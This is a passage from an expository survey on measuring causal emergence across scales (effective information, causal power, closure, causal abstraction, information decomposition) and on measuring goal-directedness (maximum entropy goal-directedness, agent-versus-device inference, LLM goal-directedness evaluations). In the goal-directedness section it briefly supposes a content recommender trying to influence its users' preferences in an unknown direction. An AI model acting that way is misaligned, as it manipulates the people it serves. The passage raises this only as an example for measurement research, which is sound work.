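Emergent complexity is 0 if one step provides the whole gain and log₂ L if all L steps provide the same amount. In the four-state example, the two steps provide 29% and 71% of the gain, so emergent complexity is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1.

Hoel compares two eight-state systems whose paths both end with two blocks of four states. In the first system, the states within each block are interchangeable. Of the final CP of 0.41, the microscale contributes 0.14 and the last merger 0.18, and emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second system, one state in each block has different transition probabilities from the others. The gains come earlier on the path, and emergent complexity is higher, at 2.56 bits. The preprint gave 2.07 bits for the second system and the same 1.67 bits for the first.

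A path from eight states to two has at most six mergers, so emergent complexity cannot exceed log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The second system scores 2.56, so its gains are almost perfectly even, but they total only 0.13, compared with 0.27 for the first. Emergent complexity measures how widely the gains are spread, not how large they are, so a system with six tiny, equal gains would get the highest possible score.

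The contributions also depend on the choice of path. The path in the table begins by merging states 1 and 2, but it could equally have begun with 1 and 3 or with 2 and 3, because the three shuffling states are interchangeable. Whichever pair the modeller merges first gets a contribution of 0.17, and the other two pairs get none. Hoel describes relying on a single path as a limitation of the theory.

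### Comparing every partition

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, remove this limitation by considering all paths at once. They calculate CP for every partition and compare it with the CP of all the finer partitions it could have come from. A partition contributes the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among those finer partitions, or nothing if it does not exceed it. The partitions that contribute form what they call the emergent hierarchy.

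In the four-state system, the microscale contributes 0.41, each of the three ways to merge two shuffling states contributes 0.17, and {1,2,3},{4} contributes 0.42. The other ten partitions contribute nothing, mostly because they group state 4 with states that behave differently. The five contributions add up to 1.35, although CP cannot exceed 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that their contributions generally don't sum to the maximum CP, so a contribution of 0.17 is not 17% of the system's causation. They mention Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, as a possible way to get contributions that do sum to the maximum.

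In their own examples, few partitions usually matter. A system of six states has a CP of 0.63 at the microscale. One grouping of the states lowers it to 0.13, while another with the same number of coarse states, which puts them into suitable pairs, raises it to 0.84. Another system has five states: one source, two that form a cycle and two sinks. Five of its 52 partitions contribute, and the one that separates the source, cycle and sinks contributes the most.

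A system with eight states has 4,140 partitions, few enough to check them all. Jansma and Hoel show five such systems with very different hierarchies. Some hierarchies are top-heavy, others gain most at intermediate scales, and in one a single macroscale provides the entire gain. They call that shape a "balloon".

They also extend emergent complexity to the whole hierarchy. Path entropy is the earlier measure averaged over many paths, so it is high when the gains are spread across levels, where a level contains all the partitions with the same number of blocks. The second measure, row negentropy, is high when the partitions within a level contribute unequally. For a system with L states at the microscale,

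row negentropy = log₂ L − average entropy of the contributions within a level.

Jansma and Hoel count a hierarchy as complex if its path entropy and the variation within its levels are both high. In the four-state system, the three partitions with three blocks contribute exactly the same amount, which lowers the variation. Two of the eight-state systems show why both measures are needed. Both are top-heavy and have similar path entropy, but one consists of two groups of interchangeable states and the other of three modules with different roles. The modular system has more variation within its levels, so it counts as more complex.

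Consistency has a smaller role here than in Hoel's version. Jansma and Hoel keep inconsistent partitions in the comparison and report, without showing the data, that excluding them made no significant difference. In principle, excluding them can matter. If state 3 of the four-state system moves to state 4 with probability 0.1, as in the earlier variation, merging states 1, 2 and 3 still raises CP from 0.37 to 0.89. That scale would then count as contributing to the hierarchy even though its coarse states don't follow their own dynamics.

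### Building a chosen hierarchy

Jansma and Hoel next ask whether a designer can control which scales contribute. They first grow networks one node at a time, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. A parameter, α, controls how strongly new links are biased toward nodes that already have many links. Setting α = 1 gives the standard method for growing a scale-free network, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few.

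Below α = 1, the contributions clustered near the microscale. They shifted to the coarse end between α = 1 and α = 1.5, as the networks condensed around a few hubs. Complexity peaked near α = 1, and Jansma and Hoel suggest that the networks there are also scale-free in a literal sense, because no single scale dominates. They expect the two kinds of scale-freeness to overlap, but not completely. The evidence is thin so far, as they grew only five networks of 40 nodes for each value of α. Because 40 states have too many partitions to check them all, they used an algorithm that repeatedly tries the most promising mergers.

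The second method gives more precise control. If a system in a cycle of states stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state with probability 0.8, merging only part of the cycle makes the description noisier. When two neighbouring states form a block, the system always remains in the block from the first state but leaves with probability 0.8 from the second, so the coarse description averages these to a 0.4 chance of leaving. Merging the whole cycle removes all the noise, because the system never leaves it. A designer can therefore set the number of coarse states by choosing how many cycles to include and how many states to leave outside them. In the systems that Jansma and Hoel built this way, with 877 partitions each, only one macroscale contributed.

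They hope that engineers will eventually use such methods on brain implants. In their view, human autonomy requires the psychological scale to contribute to how the brain works, and an implant could change that. Their claim about autonomy is a conjecture, and they have not measured a hierarchy in any brain.

### Where does the gain in CP come from?

All of these calculations set the states of each scale with equal probability. Hoel recommends this but says that CP, unlike EI, does not require it. Jansma and Hoel conclude that the earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply. They rely partly on *Consilience in Causation*, which found gains in most measures even when the coarse intervention distribution only summarized the fine one.

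CP does rise under such matched experiments. But at least for the version built from determinism and specificity, the reason is not that the coarse description carries more information. The following arithmetic is not Hoel's, though it uses only his definitions. Let C be the present state and E the next one. Under any intervention distribution,

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

specificity = H(E) / log₂ n.

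Adding these and subtracting 1 gives

CP = [H(E) − H(E|C)] / log₂ n = I(C;E) / log₂ n.

CP is therefore mutual information divided by the logarithm of the number of states. *Consilience in Causation* states the special case for uniform interventions, where the mutual information is EI. Coarse-graining always lowers the logarithm, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise the mutual information in a matched experiment.

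The four-state system shows the effect when its fine states have probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 and each block's probability is the sum of its states' probabilities.

| Partition | Mutual information | log₂ n | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1},{2},{3},{4} | 1 bit | 2 | 0.5 |
| {1,2},{3},{4} | 1 bit | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| {1,2,3},{4} | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |

CP doubles while the mutual information stays at 1 bit, so the entire gain comes from the smaller divisor, log₂ n. Similarly, if someone answers ten of twenty quiz questions correctly, deleting the other ten raises the score from 50% to 100%, but the person knows no more. In a matched experiment, CP rises exactly when the coarse description keeps a larger share of the mutual information than of log₂ n.

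The same thing happens in the system that Hoel uses to show that CP works under matched distributions. It has eight states in two blocks of four, and each state leads with equal probability to any state in its own block. If the experimenter sets all eight states equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit at both scales, while CP rises from 1/3 at the fine scale to 1 at the coarse scale. So EI shows no causal emergence, which Hoel presents as a failure of EI. He then changes the system in 50 steps until each state always returns to itself, and the gain in CP shrinks to zero. By the end, the mutual information is 3 bits at the fine scale and 1 bit at the coarse scale, but CP is 1 at both.

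Hoel deliberately removed log₂ n, the size term in EI. He argues that because this term is not scale invariant, it stops EI from tracking how causation changes between scales. This is reasonable if the question is how reliable and distinct the causal relationships are at each scale, regardless of how many there are. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the coarse scale contributes causation the fine scale lacks. In the matched experiment, the gain shows only that the fine description includes distinctions that make no difference to what happens next. Dropping them compresses the description well, but Hoel wants his measure to find more than convenient compressions.

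The version built from sufficiency and necessity has no divisor, so this argument does not apply to it. In the same matched experiment, it rises from 0.6 to 1. Pairing the fine causes with coarse effects accounts for part of the rise, bringing CP to 0.8. Merging the causes accounts for the rest, because the block {1,2,3} is necessary for the system to be in {1,2,3} next, but state 1 alone is not, since states 2 and 3 can also lead there. This second part fits Hoel's thermostat example, in which no exact arrangement of particles is necessary for the reading. It supports coarse causes better than the argument from determinism and specificity does, though it still bears more on which description picks out the relevant cause than on any extra power at the coarse scale.

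Removing the size term also makes it harder to choose a single scale. In a system of eight states that each return to themselves, every partition with at least two blocks has a CP of 1. Hoel's rule then selects the finest partition, which is the microscale. Hoel also allows a modeller to put the size term back and weigh it against CP, which can select the same scale as EI. But the theory doesn't specify how much weight to give size, so two modellers who agree on every CP value can still choose different scales.

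## What other tests show that a coarse description holds on its own?

EI and CP compare how strong causes are at different scales. Other tests check whether a coarse description works without the fine one, which it can do even if its causes are no stronger. Some tests compare a whole with its parts, and others measure how close a system's dynamics are to being reversible. A description can pass one of these tests and fail another, even in a system with four states.

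### Predicting the coarse future from the coarse past

Barnett and Seth, in *Dynamical independence* (2023), treat a coarse process as emergent if it has dynamical laws of its own, distinct from those of the fine process. They measure how far it falls short with dynamical dependence, which is the information the fine past adds about the coarse future for someone who already knows the coarse past. For a fine process X and a coarse process Z, this is

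I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z).

Z is dynamically independent if the result is 0. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition and calls it information closure.

*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) proposed an earlier form of this idea, choosing coarse variables by minimizing the Granger causality from the fine variables to them. This is the amount by which the fine variables' past improves predictions of the coarse variables beyond what the coarse variables' own past allows. The paper also noted that several coarse variables taken together may be nearly independent of the fine ones even if each is less so alone, so testing candidates one at a time could miss a good description. Barnett and Seth search for independent variables at many scales and call the result an emergence portrait. Several scales of the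 same system can therefore pass their test.

Dynamical independence is weaker than consistency in one respect, because it allows the observer to remember past blocks. For example, the partition {1,2},{3,4} is inconsistent for the system in which states 1, 2 and 3 shuffle and state 4 stays put. If all four states are equally likely and the observer knows only the present block, the exact state adds 0.23 bits about the next block. But a system that has ever been in {1,2} can never reach state 4, and one that has stayed in {3,4} for a long time is almost certainly in state 4. With a long enough memory, the observer learns nothing more about the next block from seeing the exact state.

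### Software and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues compare a closed coarse process to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. To make this precise, they sort the histories of a process into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine, the simplest model that predicts the process as well as its whole past does. The shuffling system has two causal states, {1,2,3} and {4}, because states 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities for what follows.

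A modeller can build such a model for a coarse process Z by sorting either the coarse histories or the fine histories according to what they imply for the future of Z. Rosas and colleagues call Z causally closed if both methods produce the same distinctions, and prove that this is equivalent to information closure. They add that the word "causal" is justified only if the fine description includes everything relevant. Otherwise the causal states are just the best predictors available.

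Computational closure is a different condition. It holds if the ε-machine of Z is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of X, so that a modeller can get the theory of the coarse process by coarsening the theory of the fine one. If each coarse state depends only on the present fine state, causal closure implies computational closure, but the reverse is false. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state example:

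- States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability.
- States 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability.

If all four states start out equally likely, the blocks {1,2} and {3,4} follow one another like tosses of a fair coin. The coarse process needs only one causal state, and a single state is a coarse-graining of any ε-machine, so the partition is computationally closed. Yet anyone who sees the exact state can predict the next block with certainty. Computational closure is therefore too weak to show that a coarse description holds on its own, and causal closure is the test that matters.

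A causally closed level can contain another. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walker on a network of communities, where links within a community are much stronger than links between communities. The walker's community is a closed level, and the size of that community is a coarser closed level. They also describe a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which units settle into stored patterns. The similarities between the network's present activity and each stored pattern are enough to predict the later similarities, without information about individual units.

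A system's closed coarse-grainings form a hierarchy from fine to coarse, but some are uninteresting. For example, a variable that is pure noise is closed because nothing predicts it. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare ε-machines instead of coarse-grainings. The noise has the same one-state ε-machine as a description that merges all the system's states, so they count both as trivial. They warn that ε-machines are difficult to estimate from data on large systems.

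### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models in which interventions on the coarse one match interventions on the fine one. A causal model consists of variables and a rule that determines each variable from others. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave an influential definition in 2017, with three parts:

- A map τ turns each setting of the fine variables into a setting of the coarse variables.
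- A map ω turns each allowed fine intervention into a coarse one. Every allowed coarse intervention must have at least one fine counterpart, and adding to a fine intervention must never undo part of its coarse translation.
- The two routes must agree. Intervening on the fine model and then coarsening the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the coarse model.

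In symbols, for every allowed fine intervention i,

τ(outcome of the fine model under i) = outcome of the coarse model under ω(i).

If the models are random, the two sides must have the same probability distribution.

Suppose two heaters warm a room that would otherwise be at 15°C. A is 1 when the first heater is on and 0 when it is off, and B is defined the same way for the second. Each heater adds 3 degrees when it is on, so the temperature is T = 15 + 3A + 3B. A coarse model replaces A and B with N, the number of heaters that are on, and its rule is T = 15 + 3N. Here τ maps the state (A, B, T) to (A + B, T), and ω maps the intervention do(A = a, B = b) to do(N = a + b).

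Turning on only the first heater in the fine model makes the room 18°C, which translates to N = 1 and T = 18 in the coarse model. The intervention itself translates to do(N = 1), which also gives 18°C in the coarse model. The two results match for the other three heater settings too. But if the second heater added 5 degrees, the first heater alone would give 18°C and the second alone would give 20°C. Both interventions translate to do(N = 1), for which the coarse model can give only one temperature, so no rule for calculating T from N would work.

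Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in 2019, partly because a free choice of ω can hide differences between models. In their version, τ determines ω, so some interventions have no coarse counterpart. For example, do(A = 1) has none because it leaves N at 1 or 2, depending on the other heater. Atticus Geiger (not the Geiger who worked with Rosas) and colleagues developed the theory further in 2025 as a foundation for explaining the inner workings of neural networks.

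For a Markov chain, the variables are the states at successive times, and a partition supplies both maps. A consistent partition always passes the test. The partition {1,2},{3,4} of the shuffling system fails because setting the system to state 3 and setting it to state 4 translate to the same coarse intervention but have different effects. Remembering earlier coarse states doesn't help, because the intervention sets the current state regardless of the past.

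### Wholes and parts

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues introduced the information-decomposition account in 2020, and Mediano and colleagues reviewed it in 2022. It applies only to systems with parts. It divides the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from sources taken together. For example, if a light is on exactly when two switches differ, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it.

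The practical test compares how well a coarse variable V predicts its own future with how well the parts Xᵢ predict it separately:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V later).

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, call a positive Ψ sufficient for causal emergence. They use the term for a whole that exceeds the sum of its parts, whereas Hoel uses it for a gain between scales. Two related quantities test for downward causation, where V predicts a part better than all the parts do separately, and causal decoupling, where V predicts its own future but not that of any single part.

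A good test case from Rosas and colleagues' work on closure is a ring of five cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, every cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each cell counts towards three updates, so the ring's parity (whether its number of ones is odd or even) never changes. If all arrangements are equally likely, the current parity carries 1 bit of information about the future parity, while each cell alone carries none. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, and parity is also causally closed, so the two approaches agree here.

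A serious weakness of Ψ is that it subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. Suppose V consists of two bits that never change. Each of three parts holds a copy of the first bit, and the second is the parity of three private digits, one in each part. V carries 2 bits about its own future and each part carries 1, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though 1 bit is available only from the parts together. Sas and colleagues correct this by adding back the extra amount subtracted. The simplest correction adds n − 1 times the information common to all n parts, which here gives the correct value, −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

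Finer corrections add back the information that smaller groups of parts share, but the amount of computation grows rapidly. Sas and colleagues report that the new estimators detect emergence in data from both simulated and real flocks. But a user has to choose one of several competing definitions of redundancy, and a negative score still doesn't rule emergence out.

### How nearly reversible are the dynamics?

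Zhang and colleagues look for emergence in the transition matrix without first choosing a coarse-graining. They call a system dynamically reversible if its matrix has an inverse that is also a transition matrix. This happens only if each state leads to exactly one state and no two states lead to the same one. The condition is stricter than the usual reversibility of a Markov chain, which concerns probabilities over states and not whether each individual state can be recovered.

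Few systems meet the condition exactly, so they measure closeness to it with the matrix's singular values. These show how strongly the matrix transmits differences along each of several independent directions, and a value of 0 means that the differences disappear. The measure is

Γ_α = Σ σᵢ^α,

where σᵢ are the singular values and α lies between 0 and 2. Zhang and colleagues normally use α = 1. For n states, Γ_α reaches its maximum of n only when the system is exactly reversible.

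The shuffling system has singular values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 2 and average 0.5. Zhang and colleagues discard the values at or below a threshold and average the rest. With a threshold of 0, the average rises to 1, a gain of 0.5. Liu and Zhang explain that the gain measures how much improvement a suitable coarse-graining could provide, and that a further step clusters the states to find one. The sum is still 2, so the gain here comes entirely from dividing by two directions instead of four, much like the rise in CP under matched experiments.

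### Four states that each stay put

Suppose a system has four states that each lead only to themselves, and we merge them into {1,2} and {3,4}. The coarse description is perfectly closed because the system never leaves its block, so knowing its exact state does not improve predictions of future blocks. But EI falls from 2 bits to 1 bit, and CP is 1 at both scales.

Ψ depends on how the system's parts make up its states. Suppose two switches produce the four states, with off-off as state 1, off-on as 2, on-off as 3 and on-on as 4. The partition {1,2},{3,4} then records the position of the first switch, so Ψ is 1 − 1 = 0. For the partition {1,4},{2,3}, which records whether the switches match, neither switch alone is informative and Ψ is 1 bit. EI, CP and closure give the same results for both partitions, because renaming the states turns one into the other.

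The table uses the same coding for both systems and, for Ψ, equally likely states.

| Test | {1,2,3},{4} in the shuffling system | {1,2},{3,4} in the fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| EI | rises from 0.81 bits to 1 | falls from 2 bits to 1 |
| CP | rises from 0.41 to 1 | stays at 1 |
| Dynamical dependence | 0, so independent | 0, so independent |
| Causal abstraction | passes | passes |
| Ψ | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |
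| Average singular value | rises from 0.5 to 1 | stays at 1 |

### Is a valid description enough?

Hoel argues that consistency and causal closure identify which coarse descriptions are valid but don't measure what a coarse scale contributes to a system's causal workings beyond the fine scale. His example is the eight-state version of the fixed system, whose two-block description is consistent but contributes nothing.

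He also objects to tests that rely on mutual information in observed data. In a ring of gates that copy their inputs, the mutual information depends on how varied the starting state is, even though every gate remains sufficient and necessary for the next. This is a fair criticism of Ψ, and Sas and colleagues acknowledge that information measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. The objection matters less for closure because consistency is a property of the transition probabilities, so a consistent partition has a dynamical dependence of 0 from any starting distribution.

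Defenders of closure can reply that validity is worth having in itself. Rosas and colleagues use a model of gas molecules that move at random between two chambers. The number of molecules in each chamber is closed, so someone who wants to control that number can set it, and gains no further control by choosing which molecules go where. Likewise, someone who wants the fixed system to remain in {1,2} loses nothing by ignoring the difference between states 1 and 2. Closure can also make exact simulation require much less computation. In a model of refugee movements, the computation needed to simulate every person grows with the number of people, while the computation needed to simulate only the population at each location depends mainly on the number of locations.

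This reply shows why closure is useful, but closure still doesn't measure causal contribution, so Hoel's distinction holds. Closure also gives little help in choosing a scale, since all 15 partitions of the fixed system are closed, and 14 remain after excluding the single block as trivial. But because a high causal score doesn't guarantee closure, it makes sense to check closure first and then ask what, if anything, the coarse scale improves.

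### A property, a coarse-graining and a comparison

Liu and Zhang build this division into a general definition of emergence. They represent each description using category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, and treat a coarse-graining as a map that preserves how the arrows combine. Emergence then requires an allowed coarse-graining that does more than rename things and that improves a chosen property, such as EI or average reversibility. Closure is one of the conditions for allowing a coarse-graining, and Liu and Zhang say explicitly that it is not evidence of emergence by itself.

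Causal abstraction belongs there too, since a description that merges every state into one would pass its test. Ψ fits the scheme less well because it compares a coarse variable with separate parts rather than with a finer description of the whole.

The definition doesn't require dynamics. Liu and Zhang take two networks of 450 nodes and merge each into nine communities. Merging raises path efficiency, link density and clustering in the network with dense communities and sparse links between them, but lowers all three in the network whose communities form a ring. The amount of coarsening is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

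Liu and Zhang also acknowledge that, with such a permissive definition, a claim of emergence may mean only that a preferred description scores better on a preferred measure, unless researchers justify the property and the allowed coarse-grainings independently. They recommend fixing both before looking for a favourable description.

| Criterion | What it needs as input | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
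| EI | Transition probabilities and candidate partitions | One scale, unless several tie |
| CP | Transition probabilities, an intervention distribution and candidate partitions | Several scales, each with a contribution |
| Dynamical independence | A model or time series, and candidate coarse variables | Yes or no for each candidate, with a degree of dependence; several can pass |
| Causal and computational closure | The statistics of the fine process over time, and a coarse-graining | Yes or no for each candidate; several can pass |
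| Causal abstraction | Two causal models, a map between their variables and a map between their interventions | Yes or no |
| Information decomposition (Ψ) | Data on the parts and on a coarse variable at two times; corrected versions also need a definition of redundancy | Yes or inconclusive |
| Dynamical reversibility | A transition matrix and a threshold | A degree of emergence for the system; clustering then gives one scale |

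## How is goal-directedness measured?

The tests so far apply to gases as well as animals, because they concern only how one state leads to another. Most researchers who try to measure goal-directedness start instead from Dennett's intentional stance, on which it makes sense to treat a system as having goals if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Someone who assumes that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20°C can predict when the heater will come on without knowing anything about the wiring. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is less useful because, as *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out, it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola.

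A goal can only be a good or bad predictor compared with some alternative, and the measures differ mainly in which alternative they use.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), an observer starts with a causal model and picks a decision variable D, whose values are the system's possible actions, and a target variable T. A utility function U represents the candidate goal by assigning a number to each value of T. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy is how much better the observer can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it picks actions uniformly at random.

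Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on (S), moves left or right (D), and either gets the cheese or doesn't (T). The utility U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

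To get predictions from U, an observer needs a view on how well the mouse pursues it. A model that assumed perfect pursuit would give probability 0 to any mistake, and this mouse makes one a fifth of the time. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach it. This policy is as random as it can be while still doing that well, so it adds no assumptions about the system beyond its level of success. For a single decision it has the form

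π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]), summed over all actions d′,

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of action d in situation s. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy settles on the best action. A negative β favours the worst one.

The score uses whichever of these policies best predicts the actual policy π:

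MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(D | what D depends on) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over all decisions, and |D| is the number of actions available at each. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the action, and the second measures how well a uniform guess predicts it.

For the mouse, moving towards the cheese has a utility of 1 and moving away has −1, so the model predicts a move towards it with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for a uniform guess. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms, each about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

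In this example, the mutual information between the side the cheese is on and the direction the mouse moves is also 0.19 nats. But MEG and mutual information can differ. If the mouse always went left, its MEG for the goal of being on the left would be the full 0.69 nats, while the mutual information between its direction and the cheese's location would be zero.

### Bounds, units and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that

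0 ≤ MEG_U(π) ≤ Σ log |D|.

A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum rises with the number of actions and decisions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than purely random, and a task with more actions or decisions can provide more evidence.

They also prove that replacing U with aU + b, for any a other than 0, leaves the score unchanged. A measure needs a property like this because the units of utility are arbitrary. *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates the standard theorem that preferences satisfying four axioms determine a utility function only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. Earlier methods that put U directly into the formula with β fixed at 1 give scores that change when U is rescaled. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average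 log probability would be −0.13 with U but −0.018 with 2U, so a change of units would make the same mouse look more goal-directed. With MEG, doubling U halves the best β, so the score stays the same.

Because a can be negative, a mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result is an accident. They note that one could instead make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

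Under maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the maximum entropy policy is uniform and predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that in a grid with no cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at cheese. This seems fine if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, since we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a grid that has none.

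### When the goal is unknown

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases they calculate MEG for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest score. The class can include every function of T. For the mouse, T has only two values, so only three functions matter: one that ranks getting the cheese higher, one that ranks not getting it higher, and one that ranks the two equally. For a system that follows instructions, T should include the instruction as well as the result, because the instruction determines which results count as success.

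If T includes the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is large enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. They avoid the problem by choosing targets that exclude the actions, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

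They also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose that some variables M block every path in the causal model that connects the decisions D with T, whether D influences T along that path or both depend on a common cause. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_M(D),

where each side allows every utility function of its target. If the state of the world tomorrow is the only link between an agent's actions and next week, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer therefore doesn't have to look far into the future for evidence. The condition also holds when T is simply a coarser version of M. It fails for the mouse if M is only the mouse's final position, because S affects both which way the mouse moves and whether it gets the cheese, and the final position doesn't block that path. The mouse scores 0.19 for the cheese but 0 for position alone, since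 it ends up on the left half the time.

### Computing the score over many steps

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with actions, in which the next state depends on the present state and the chosen action, and each state has a utility. The value of an action now includes what it makes possible later, so the calculation works backwards from the last step:

Q_t(d, s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′, s′)) ].

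Here Q_t(d, s) is the value of action d in state s at time t, and s′ is the next state. For positive β, the logarithm of the sum acts as a smoothed maximum over the next actions d′. The model policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q_t). The algorithm searches for the best β:

1. Choose a starting β and calculate the model policy.
2. Subtract the model policy's expected utility from that of the actual policy.
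3. Add a fraction of the difference to β.
4. Repeat until β settles, then compare the model's predictions with uniform chance.

The mouse's expected utility is 0.6 and the model's is 0 at β = 0, so β increases. If each step adds the whole difference, β goes from 0 to 0.6, then to 0.66, and approaches 0.69. The search can't stop at the wrong value, because predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies.

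If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG. Both versions require running policies in the environment, so recordings of the system alone are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues tested both on a 4-by-10 grid called CliffWorld, and warn that the computation may be intractable for large problems.

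### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with a more demanding alternative than chance. They call a system a device if a rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs, and an agent if it chooses its outputs to pursue a goal. Any system can be described either way, so they calculate how probable its observed actions are under each kind of description. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

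P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. By this measure, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to classify as an agent, because describing its mechanism takes a huge list of weights, while describing its goal only takes "win the game".

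They tested the idea with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move (one of four) and the kind of cell ahead (one of six), so it had 24 situations to distinguish. An agent knew its row and column, had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and took a best move with some fixed probability. The table gives the negative log probability of each path in nats, so a lower number means a better explanation.

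| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct path is about 940 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description, a difference of 6.85 nats. The slow path is even stronger evidence for an agent, which Orseau and colleagues attribute to how hard that balloon was to reach. For the path that changes course, the agent score depends on whether agents are allowed to switch goals. If they are not, the score is 92.14 and the path is more probable under the device description.

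The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. Its posterior probability of being a device is 0.92, but neither description fits. Guessing uniformly among four moves would give 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, which is better than either description. MEG handles this case better because it gives a uniformly random policy a score of 0.

In the general version of the theory, a device can be any computer program, and shorter programs get more weight. A device program can include an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the program's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this equivalence between agents and devices.

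Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a related ratio. It compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. They approximate the ratio by training a classifier to tell which method produced a given policy.

### Ability and effort

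A system can fail at a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, say that earlier measures, including MEG, often equate goal-directedness with performance. They define it instead as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the system's abilities − random performance).

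Two mice can each reach the cheese 80% of the time for different reasons. The first has a perfect sense of smell but ignores it a fifth of the time, while the second always follows its sense of smell, which is wrong a fifth of the time. With the same utilities as before, GD is 0.6/1 = 0.6 for the first mouse and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second. MEG is 0.19 for both if the model includes only the true position of the cheese. But if the model also includes what the second mouse smelled, and makes its decision depend on that smell, the second mouse's MEG rises to 0.69. So the criticism of MEG is fair only when the model leaves out what limits the system.

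Estimating the best performance given a system's abilities is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build towers from three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10% each time. They used four main tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks.
- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and divides the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
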